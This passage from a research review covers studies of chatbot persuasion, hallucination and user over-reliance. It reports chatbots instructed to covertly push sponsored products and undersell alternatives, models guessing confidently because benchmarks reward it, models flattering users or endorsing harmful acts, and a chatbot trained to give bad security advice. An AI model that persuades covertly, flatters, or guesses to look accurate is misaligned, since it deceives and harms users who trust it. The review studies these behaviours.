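| Professional financial adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The two chatbots were about equally influential. If the disclosure had made investors sceptical, the bank's chatbot should have moved their choices less in both directions. Investors followed the lay advisers less, but this doesn't show that people take a human's financial interest more seriously, because there was no comparison group in which the human advisers' interest was undisclosed.

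The disclosure also failed to protect people who would probably have chosen well alone. Among investors for whom Fund B was better, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did when the bank's chatbot promoted Fund A. These investors may have been relying on the familiar rule that a low annual fee is good, which happened to give the right answer but was easy for a chatbot to argue against. Investors were only slightly less satisfied with the bank's chatbot when it had led them to the worse fund (3.76 out of 5, compared with 3.98), so most had apparently not noticed.

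In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) told people which choices were being promoted, whereas Greubel and colleagues never told investors which choice the bank wanted. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, in which a random one in five books were "sponsored". When a search engine put sponsored books at the top of its results, 22.4% of participants chose one, hardly more than chance. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to promote sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. Only 22% of that chatbot's users reported noticing any bias.

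In another version, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and they labeled each promoted book "Sponsored". Even so, 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored book, and the drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. No book was the wrong choice, so these figures don't measure over-reliance. Participants were also about as willing to give up their book for a dollar whether or not a chatbot had persuaded them to choose it.

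The chatbots' methods help explain why the label had so little effect. They praised the sponsored books, but participants were most likely to choose one when the chatbot also undersold the alternatives by adding caveats or describing them briefly and flatly. The label marked only the sponsored book, so it gave participants no warning that the chatbot was underselling the others. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

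### Why a partisan warning worked and a financial disclosure did not

The contrast is partly due to imprecise estimates. The longer partisan warning reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28%. The label on sponsored books reduced the chatbot's advantage over the search engine by about 15%, with a margin of error from roughly no reduction to a reduction of a third. The label may therefore have worked as well as the partisan warning, even though the experiment couldn't detect an effect. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran about three weeks apart. Imprecision is a weaker explanation for the index-fund result, because a rough calculation from its published standard errors suggests that the disclosure reduced the chatbot's overall influence by 14% at most.

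One likely reason is that the partisan warning told people which way the chatbot leaned. An investor who knows only that the bank prefers one of two funds can't tell whether to move towards the recommendation or away from it. The general warning in the political experiment also didn't give the direction of the bias, and it also failed. But the book labels revealed the direction and had at most a modest effect, so knowing it doesn't seem to be enough.

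The political participants also started with an opinion, which they could keep if they distrusted ChatGPT. Investors who distrusted the chatbot still had to compare two sets of fees. Many would have compared them correctly, but they had not chosen an answer before the advice arrived, and some may not have been confident enough to overrule it.

DiGiuseppe and Robison favour the explanation that group loyalty makes people defend their beliefs harder against a source that seems to belong to the other side. The extra arguing in the transcripts supports this. However, the warning had no detectably stronger effect on committed partisans or on people who strongly disliked the other party. It also worked when the mistaken belief went against the participant's own party, as with Republicans who supported rent control. Participants may have been defending their own opinions more than their party's.

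People may also separate a chatbot from the company behind it. The partisan warning told people that slanted training material could distort the chatbot answers they were about to read, whereas the bank disclosure told them who would benefit. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of calculator could accept that the bank is self-interested and still trust the chatbot's answers. Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar about the book labels, which identified the promoted products but did not help people recognise the chatbot's arguments as a sales pitch. When the researchers explained the whole experiment to participants, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about five percentage points, and it fell as much among those who had seen the labels as among those who had not.

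Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. Researchers could do so by telling one group of investors that the bank profits from one of the funds, a second group which fund it is, and a third that the bank has instructed the chatbot to recommend that fund. If only the third message made investors follow the advice less, people would be discounting a chatbot's advice only when they believed somebody had tampered with the chatbot itself. In a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Fabian Herweg, one of the researchers behind the index-fund experiment, argues that regulators should look at the objectives built into an advice system because disclosing the use of AI is not enough.

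### No emotion and no judgement

Before ChatGPT, *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) explored the idea that people might prefer algorithms as decision-makers because algorithms can't be won over. *Lay Belief about AI and Its Decision-Making* (Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, 2026) found in two studies that people still see AI as deciding by reason and humans as deciding by emotion.

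In a third study, the belief that AI is rational seemed to affect what people did. In the experiment, reported in UCD Michael Smurfit Graduate Business School's *People act more rationally when interacting with AI*, participants played a game in which a partner proposed to split a dollar, keeping 90 cents and offering them 10. Rejecting the offer would leave both players with nothing, so people who care only about money should accept, but many reject such offers as unfair. Participants were more likely to accept when they thought the partner was an AI, and a statistical analysis linked this to that belief.

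The researchers conclude that people reason less emotionally when they think their partner does too. A simpler explanation is that people reject unfair offers to punish whoever made them, and see no point in punishing a machine. The result suggests that people will accept worse terms from an AI than from a person, which matters if companies use AI to negotiate. Because the partner was competing for the money rather than giving advice, the result doesn't show that people will also accept worse advice from an AI.

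Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined a problem such as heavy credit card debt. For some the cause was beyond their control, such as medical bills, and for others it was embarrassing, such as frivolous spending. Most people wanted to discuss the problem with a human adviser unless the cause was embarrassing.

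The second experiment, with 744 people, also varied how competent the advisers seemed. Participants favoured AI more when the problem was more embarrassing and when the AI seemed more skilled. The researchers conclude that people weigh an adviser's competence against the risk of being judged. Together, these two factors were a better predictor of whether people would disclose a problem than either was alone.

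In the third experiment, participants described a real embarrassing problem with money or technology to a human or an AI adviser, and earned more for revealing more. They tried to justify their behaviour in 33% of the descriptions written for a human and 15% of those written for an AI. Such frankness may improve the advice. According to So, however, AI loses this advantage if people worry that another person will eventually read what they told it.

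Participants generally rated human advisers as more competent, so those who chose AI to avoid embarrassment were not over-trusting it. They seem to have known they were giving up some expertise. The choice could still leave them worse off if the AI's advice is poor, or if a chatbot that never disapproves of them also fails to point out their mistakes.

One experiment suggests that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is an AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* explains why the opposite might be expected. Being corrected can make people feel foolish, which gives them a motive to dismiss the person who corrected them. They should fear a machine's judgment less, and they may also assume that it is objective. But the rest of the paper's title says that the chatbots worked "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". *Generative AI, Health Misinformation,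 and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, summarises what appears to be the same experiment, in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, but it fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human.

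## False answers: how common they are and whether users notice

The most accurate current model gives a wrong answer to about 12% of difficult factual questions. Some other models give fewer wrong answers because they decline more questions. People are bad at telling which answers are wrong. In one experiment, they did little better than chance. In another, 12 of 15 participants followed at least some of a chatbot's bad advice about securing a computer.

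### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow recurring patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only get one right reliably if it has seen it. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least the share that appear only once in its training text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of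 birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably never appear. The model has still learned that a date follows the words "was born on", so it can give a wrong date for those.

This result assumes that the training text contains no mistakes. Real text does, which should make errors more common. Other errors don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes text as tokens such as "EEP" and not as letters. A newer model spelled the word out before answering and counted correctly.

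Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it has no good answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave some.

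Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others. The first declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and, on average, scores 70 and gives 30 false answers. A developer who wants a high score will prefer the second model.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability p of being right can expect

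expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With a 60% chance it would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. At exactly 75%, answering and declining are worth the same. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above a 67% chance.) Under the usual grading t is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making.

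*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers then tried to reduce errors by having each model answer every question twice, check whether its two answers agreed, and decline to answer if they did not. The table gives the share of questions each model got right and wrong, calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

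| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

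That shows a conflict between accuracy and restraint, but not how much the conflict affects developers' choices. A company can reward its models for declining to answer regardless of what public tests measure, and some evidently do. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. On the same questions, the company's later GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made far fewer errors, although its accuracy was slightly lower.

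The models in the experiment were also overconfident. Kalai and colleagues told each model that declining a question would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, so answering was worthwhile only if the model had more than a 75% chance of being right. The same threshold applies when a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. All four models scored below zero on that scale, which means that fewer than three in four of the answers each model gave were right, and that each would have done better to decline every question. When the threshold rose to 90%, the models declined more often but still scored below zero.

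### How often current models are wrong

Error rates have fallen a good deal since then. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. Their company, Artificial Analysis, scores each model by subtracting the percentage of questions it gets wrong from the percentage it gets right. Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

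Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now has the best score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that leaves out questions that had become too easy. The model got 79% of the questions right, and its score implies that it got about 12% wrong. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong about one time in eight.

The "hallucination rate" is the figure most likely to reach headlines, and it is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. This means that when the model lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it holds back, not that 57% of all its answers are false.

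Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate in the test, 4%, so at most 4% of all its answers were wrong. But its net score was no higher than 64, which means it got no more than about two thirds of the questions right. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, 8%, but it is tiny by current standards and presumably scored well because it declines most questions.

New models don't always guess less than the ones they replace. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions on the original test right, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% against 63.6%. By those figures, the newer model answered about 24% of all questions wrongly and the older one about 22%. Claude Opus 5 had a higher net score than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%,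 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

These rates are for hard questions that test what a model can recall, so they would overstate how often models make errors in a typical conversation about cooking or grammar. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them, because a search can fail to find the answer and a model trained to guess may then guess.

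Audits of answers about the news have also found problems with chatbots that search. The best-known audit, published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC in October 2025, found significant issues in 45% of answers. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited that figure in July 2026, although the figure describes assistants from more than a year ago. The 45% also includes answers that made true claims but had problems with sourcing, which affected 31% of all answers, so it is not the share of answers that were false.

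Counting false statements can also miss faults. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement. A user who checked only the facts in such an answer would not find these faults.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Most users probably don't check chatbots' answers. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The rest have to judge an answer by what they already know and by how it reads.

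*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people can judge whether a model's answers are right. The 301 American participants, recruited through Prolific, each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, as a measure of its confidence, but did not show it to participants.

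In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations and generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who expected the models to be as accurate as they were used to would have seemed overconfident.

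That explanation doesn't cover why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often participants put more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants did so 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached participants. This gives reason to doubt the users in KFF's poll who were confident that they could tell true health information from false.

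A second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while a third version had no explanation, only the answer and a statement of confidence. Participants believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and those with short ones more than those with no explanation. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation).

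Perceived feelings or impartiality can't easily explain the effect of length, because participants read explanations from the same models in every version. The effect fits the simpler idea that people take a well-written explanation as a sign of competence. Participants did pay attention to what the explanations said, since their confidence dropped sharply when one opened with "I am not sure". But the models gave little such warning by default.

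Participants with multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that they accepted about 86% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. Accepting so many wrong answers is over-reliance, but participants did slightly worse than the model when they overruled it. They were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time, so they would have scored slightly higher by copying it throughout. Nobody recorded what participants would have answered alone, so the study can't show how often seeing a model's answer led someone to abandon a right one.

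### Following bad advice

Shekar and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) asked 300 people without medical training to judge answers to medical questions written by doctors or by a language model. Physicians had rated the model's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they were likely to follow them, even though some of the advice was potentially harmful. This shows over-trust but not quite over-reliance, because participants only reported what they would do. The model is also several generations old.

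People can also fail to use a chatbot's correct answers. In a study in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked them what the condition might be and where to seek help. Some used a language model, and the rest used any source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the comparison group. Users often left out important symptoms, which is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. Sometimes a model mentioned the right condition and the user did not pass it on. This is under-reliance, and a more trusting user would have done better in some of these conversations.

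A small study of computer security gives the clearest case of over-reliance, because the researchers knew the advice was bad and looked at what people did with it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 Windows users, none of whom worked in security, that they were trying out a chatbot for setting up a work laptop. Each completed five tasks, such as choosing a password and configuring a firewall. After the third task, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as using passwords of three or four characters, running several antivirus programs at once, or turning off the screen lock.

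Eight of the 15 participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. With so few people, the share who would follow all of it could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly four fifths. The set-up also encouraged obedience, because participants had no internet access, believed their employer had supplied the chatbot, had instructions to act on its advice, and faced no consequences for mistakes.

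Many of them complied without trusting the chatbot. Lit and colleagues classed 17 of 28 ratings of the bad chatbot as distrust, but some of the participants who gave those ratings did what it said anyway. One participant with no experience of firewalls followed the firewall instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". The gap between trust and behaviour may be wider than these ratings suggest, because the researchers relied partly on participants' actions to decide whether a middling rating counted as trust.

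Whether participants recognized the bad advice depended on what they already knew. One participant in six trusted the bad advice about screen locks, which most people use every day. Four in six trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs, which sounds like extra protection but can make the programs interfere with one another. Participants also lost trust when a chatbot directed them to a button or menu that wasn't there, because they could see the mistake at once.

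The supposedly good chatbot made some unplanned mistakes. It told some participants that they could keep two antivirus programs if only one scanned continuously, and none of them questioned this. Some participants distrusted its correct advice to leave the firewall on its default settings because they had expected to have to do something. People can therefore accept wrong answers and reject right ones from the same source because they judge each answer by how well it fits their expectations.

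### Whether better models solve the problem

Better models should reduce the number of errors that people accept, even if people get no better at spotting them. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments accepted wrong answers to roughly 40 of every 100 questions. If a model is wrong on only 12 in 100, a user who believes everything it says will accept 12. That user would have to ask more than three times as many questions, or much harder ones, to end up with as many false beliefs as before. Both are possible, since people ask more of a tool that works, but there would still be fewer errors per question.

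The remaining errors may well be harder to catch. A user who rejected 22% of wrong answers, as participants in those experiments did, would correctly reject about one answer in nine from a model that was wrong half the time, but only about one in 38 from a model that was wrong 12% of the time. People trust an algorithm less after seeing it fail, so someone who rarely sees a failure has little reason to keep checking. The remaining errors are also likely to concern obscure facts, which the user is less likely to know. This is an inference from several findings, as none of these studies compared how well people catch the mistakes of older and newer models.

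How a model behaves when it lacks the answer matters for users who can't spot errors. On the Artificial Analysis test, Claude Fable 5.2 gave at least 13 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also roughly ten more wrong ones. The extra right answers are worth the extra errors in a pub quiz, but the errors could do serious harm if the questions were about drug doses.

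## Slanted and flattering answers that users take for objective

An answer can favour a political side or flatter the user even when every fact in it is correct, so checking the facts won't reveal the problem. People in experiments often missed both the slant and the flattery. Training a chatbot to be warm can also lead it to make more factual errors, so a chatbot that seems to have feelings may deserve less trust than a colder one.

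### Political slant in chatbots' answers

Researchers usually test a model's political slant with a questionnaire, and most models come out left of centre. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites one audit in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass quiz. In another, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. The evidence on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is mixed. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some evaluations that place it with the left-leaning majority and one that found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

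Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and colleagues asked 10,007 Americans to judge anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

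These ratings measure how slanted the answers seem, which may differ from how slanted they are. A correct answer about climate change can look left-wing to someone who thinks warming is a hoax. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant and were more satisfied, but an answer that seems more neutral isn't necessarily better. The ratings show that people can notice slant when researchers show them competing answers and ask about it. Outside a study, chatbot users usually see one answer, and nobody prompts them to look for bias.

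Asking a chatbot to check a text for bias may not help. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content.

A model's slant also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 Pew survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of questions, depending on the model. The range was 14% to 43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and 85% to 93% when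 the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that some of the left-wing slant that audits find in AI models is a kind of flattery. When asked which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe that user, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's description of its user may not reveal what drives its answers. The wording of the Republican prompt is also a problem, because it began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which a model might take as an instruction to answer like a Republican.

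Timoneda's own audit avoided that ambiguity and was closer to ordinary use. Its scripted users revealed their opinions over several turns before asking a question. It covered 7,500 conversations with six models available in July 2026. In some, the user asked whether abortion should be legal and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They counted replies that described both sides without endorsing either as taking no position. Timoneda averaged the remaining scores separately for users with different views, and the table gives the lowest and highest averages.

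| Model | Replies taking no position | Lowest and highest averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Near the middle |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Most of the models took no side on abortion most of the time, so users would often be right to see them as impartial on this topic. The exception was GPT-5.5, which favoured legal abortion in nearly all its answers to strongly liberal users but offered strongly conservative users a compromise. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users but only 3% of those to everyone else.

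Users are unlikely to notice such differences because each sees only their own conversation. Timoneda points out that someone who gets a balanced answer can't know that another user got a partisan one.

Users' views influenced the models much less on questions with a settled answer. Five of the six models kept the same position on climate change and Nazism whoever was asking. All six moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda takes this as evidence that developers chose to make the models restrained on politics.

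These results may not hold for models released since July. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberal and conservative users, but Grok 4.3 stopped adapting to liberals. Timoneda also tested GPT-5.5, Claude and Grok through programming interfaces, without any instructions that the companies' own apps add, so the models may behave differently in those apps.

### How slanted text changes opinions

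Slanted text can change readers' opinions slightly even when every statement in it is true. Matthew Shu, Daniel Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people read about two little-known events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 over the representation of ethnic minorities in universities. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), some participants read Wikipedia's entries and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. Other groups read liberal or conservative versions that the researchers asked GPT-4o to write.

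Participants then gave their opinions on related matters, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of the summaries requested in neutral terms averaged 3.57 (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). Both accounts describe this 0.1-point difference as a shift from a moderate towards a somewhat liberal stance, which makes it sound larger than it is.

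GPT-4o's summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia did, but the comparison doesn't show which source was closer to neutral. The deliberately liberal summaries moved readers of all political views, while the conservative ones had a significant effect only on conservatives. Karell thinks summaries of well-known events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, would probably have had no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. He also suggests that small effects could add up over many questions, but the study didn't test this.

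An assistant that suggests what to write can change opinions more. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 people in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that the researchers had programmed to favour testing. As they typed, it suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing tab. A second group wrote alone, and a third read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it.

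On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The assistant also shifted opinions more than the list of arguments did. About 30% of its users accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too. This is surprising because we would expect people who reject every suggestion to disagree most with the assistant.

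In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used a slanted assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

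Warnings can work in other settings. Telling people that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it less persuasive, perhaps because they could argue back, whereas people using the writing assistant were composing the arguments themselves. Williams-Ceci suspects that writing in a more biased way changed what people thought, though the experiments weren't designed to establish why their views changed. If so, the assistant's influence may depend little on whether people trust it.

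*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested more directly whether slanted information has more influence on people who think machines are objective. Participants used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers varied whether the information favoured this voting system and whether the tool flattered the user. The slant strongly affected participants' opinions, and flattery had a smaller effect.

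The slant had more effect on people who believed in the machine heuristic, as the theory of perceived impartiality predicts, but less effect on people who already trusted AI. A survey of trust alone would therefore have misidentified the most vulnerable people. The researchers measured these beliefs but didn't change them, so something else about the people who hold them could explain the pattern.

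### Flattery in personal advice

Flattery slants an answer towards the person asking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers gave AI models general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged these posters to be wrong. The researchers also tested thousands of statements about harmful behaviour, such as deceit and illegal acts, and the models endorsed the behaviour 47% of the time. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel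 called ‘AITA’*, gives the example of someone who left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park with no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable" for looking for a bin. Reddit users replied that visitors should take their rubbish home.

The 49% figure is apparently a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase such as a rise from 20% to 30%. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people endorsed the user's actions in 39% of replies to general requests for advice, while the models' rate was 47 points higher, or about 86%. On the Reddit posts, the models' rate was 51% and the human rate was 0%, because the researchers had picked only posts that readers condemned. A relative increase from zero can't be calculated, but the two gaps average 49 points.

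The 47% for harmful behaviour can also mislead, because it doesn't cover all the models' replies. Cheng and colleagues calculated the rate as

endorsement rate = explicit endorsements / (explicit endorsements + explicit refusals to endorse)

and left out replies that did neither. For a typical model, that left about 1,400 of some 6,500 replies, so explicit endorsements made up only about one in ten of all replies. Some of the others may have endorsed the behaviour implicitly, by helping without objecting. Cheng and colleagues also found that models endorsed users more than people did when they counted the replies in other ways.

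The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than the results from general requests for advice. The models could give only two verdicts on each post, so a model guessing at random would have sided with the poster about half the time. To tell flattery from poor judgement, we would need to know how often the same models blamed posters whom Reddit had cleared.

The tests took place between March and August 2025, on models as old as Gemini 1.5 Flash and as new as GPT-5. Current models may flatter less. When the paper came out in March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy.

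### What flattery does to people

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that even one interaction with a flattering chatbot made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility and repair relationships. Even so, they trusted the flattering chatbot more.

The preprint describes two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

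The table shows how average ratings in the flattered groups differed from those in the criticised groups.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's performance | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's morality | +6% | +9% |
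| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

Willingness to repair the relationship meant that participants agreed they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. Nobody checked whether they later apologised.

Neither experiment had a neutral chatbot, so the differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism. A chatbot that calls someone's behaviour morally unacceptable could make them feel less in the right and like the chatbot less, even if flattery had no effect.

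It is also unclear which chatbot gave better advice about the real conflicts. The researchers had asked participants to recall ambiguous disputes, and had instructed the critical chatbot to condemn the participants whatever had happened. It may have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict can change how people see their own conduct, but it doesn't show that the flattered participants were more mistaken than the criticised ones. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because the flattering reply contradicted the judgement of many readers.

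Participants called the flattering and critical chatbots objective equally often. Some who had used the flattering one described it as "fair" or said it gave an "honest assessment". The words people choose when describing a chatbot are only an indirect sign of whether they noticed flattery, so Stanford University's account may go too far in suggesting that users couldn't tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable. Dan Jurafsky, the paper's senior author, says users know that models flatter them but don't realise that flattery is making them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

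Flattery may be hard to recognise because the models rarely said outright that the user was right. One user asked about having misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship. The reply sounds like a considered assessment, but it excuses the lying.

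The chatbot's verdict seems to matter more than its tone. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that a more neutral delivery of the same content made no difference to the results. Rewriting the replies to the imagined conflicts in the voice of a close friend also didn't change how right people felt they were.

The friendly voice reduced the effect of flattery on trust. The preprint's estimates imply that flattery raised trust in the chatbot's morality by about 0.6 points, on a scale from 0 to 7, when the reply sounded like a machine, but made almost no difference when it sounded like a friend. The gap between these two effects could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2 points. If further studies confirm it, people may discount praise from a friend but accept the same praise from a machine as an impartial judgement. People who see a chatbot as impartial would then be more open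 to its flattery than people who see it as a companion.

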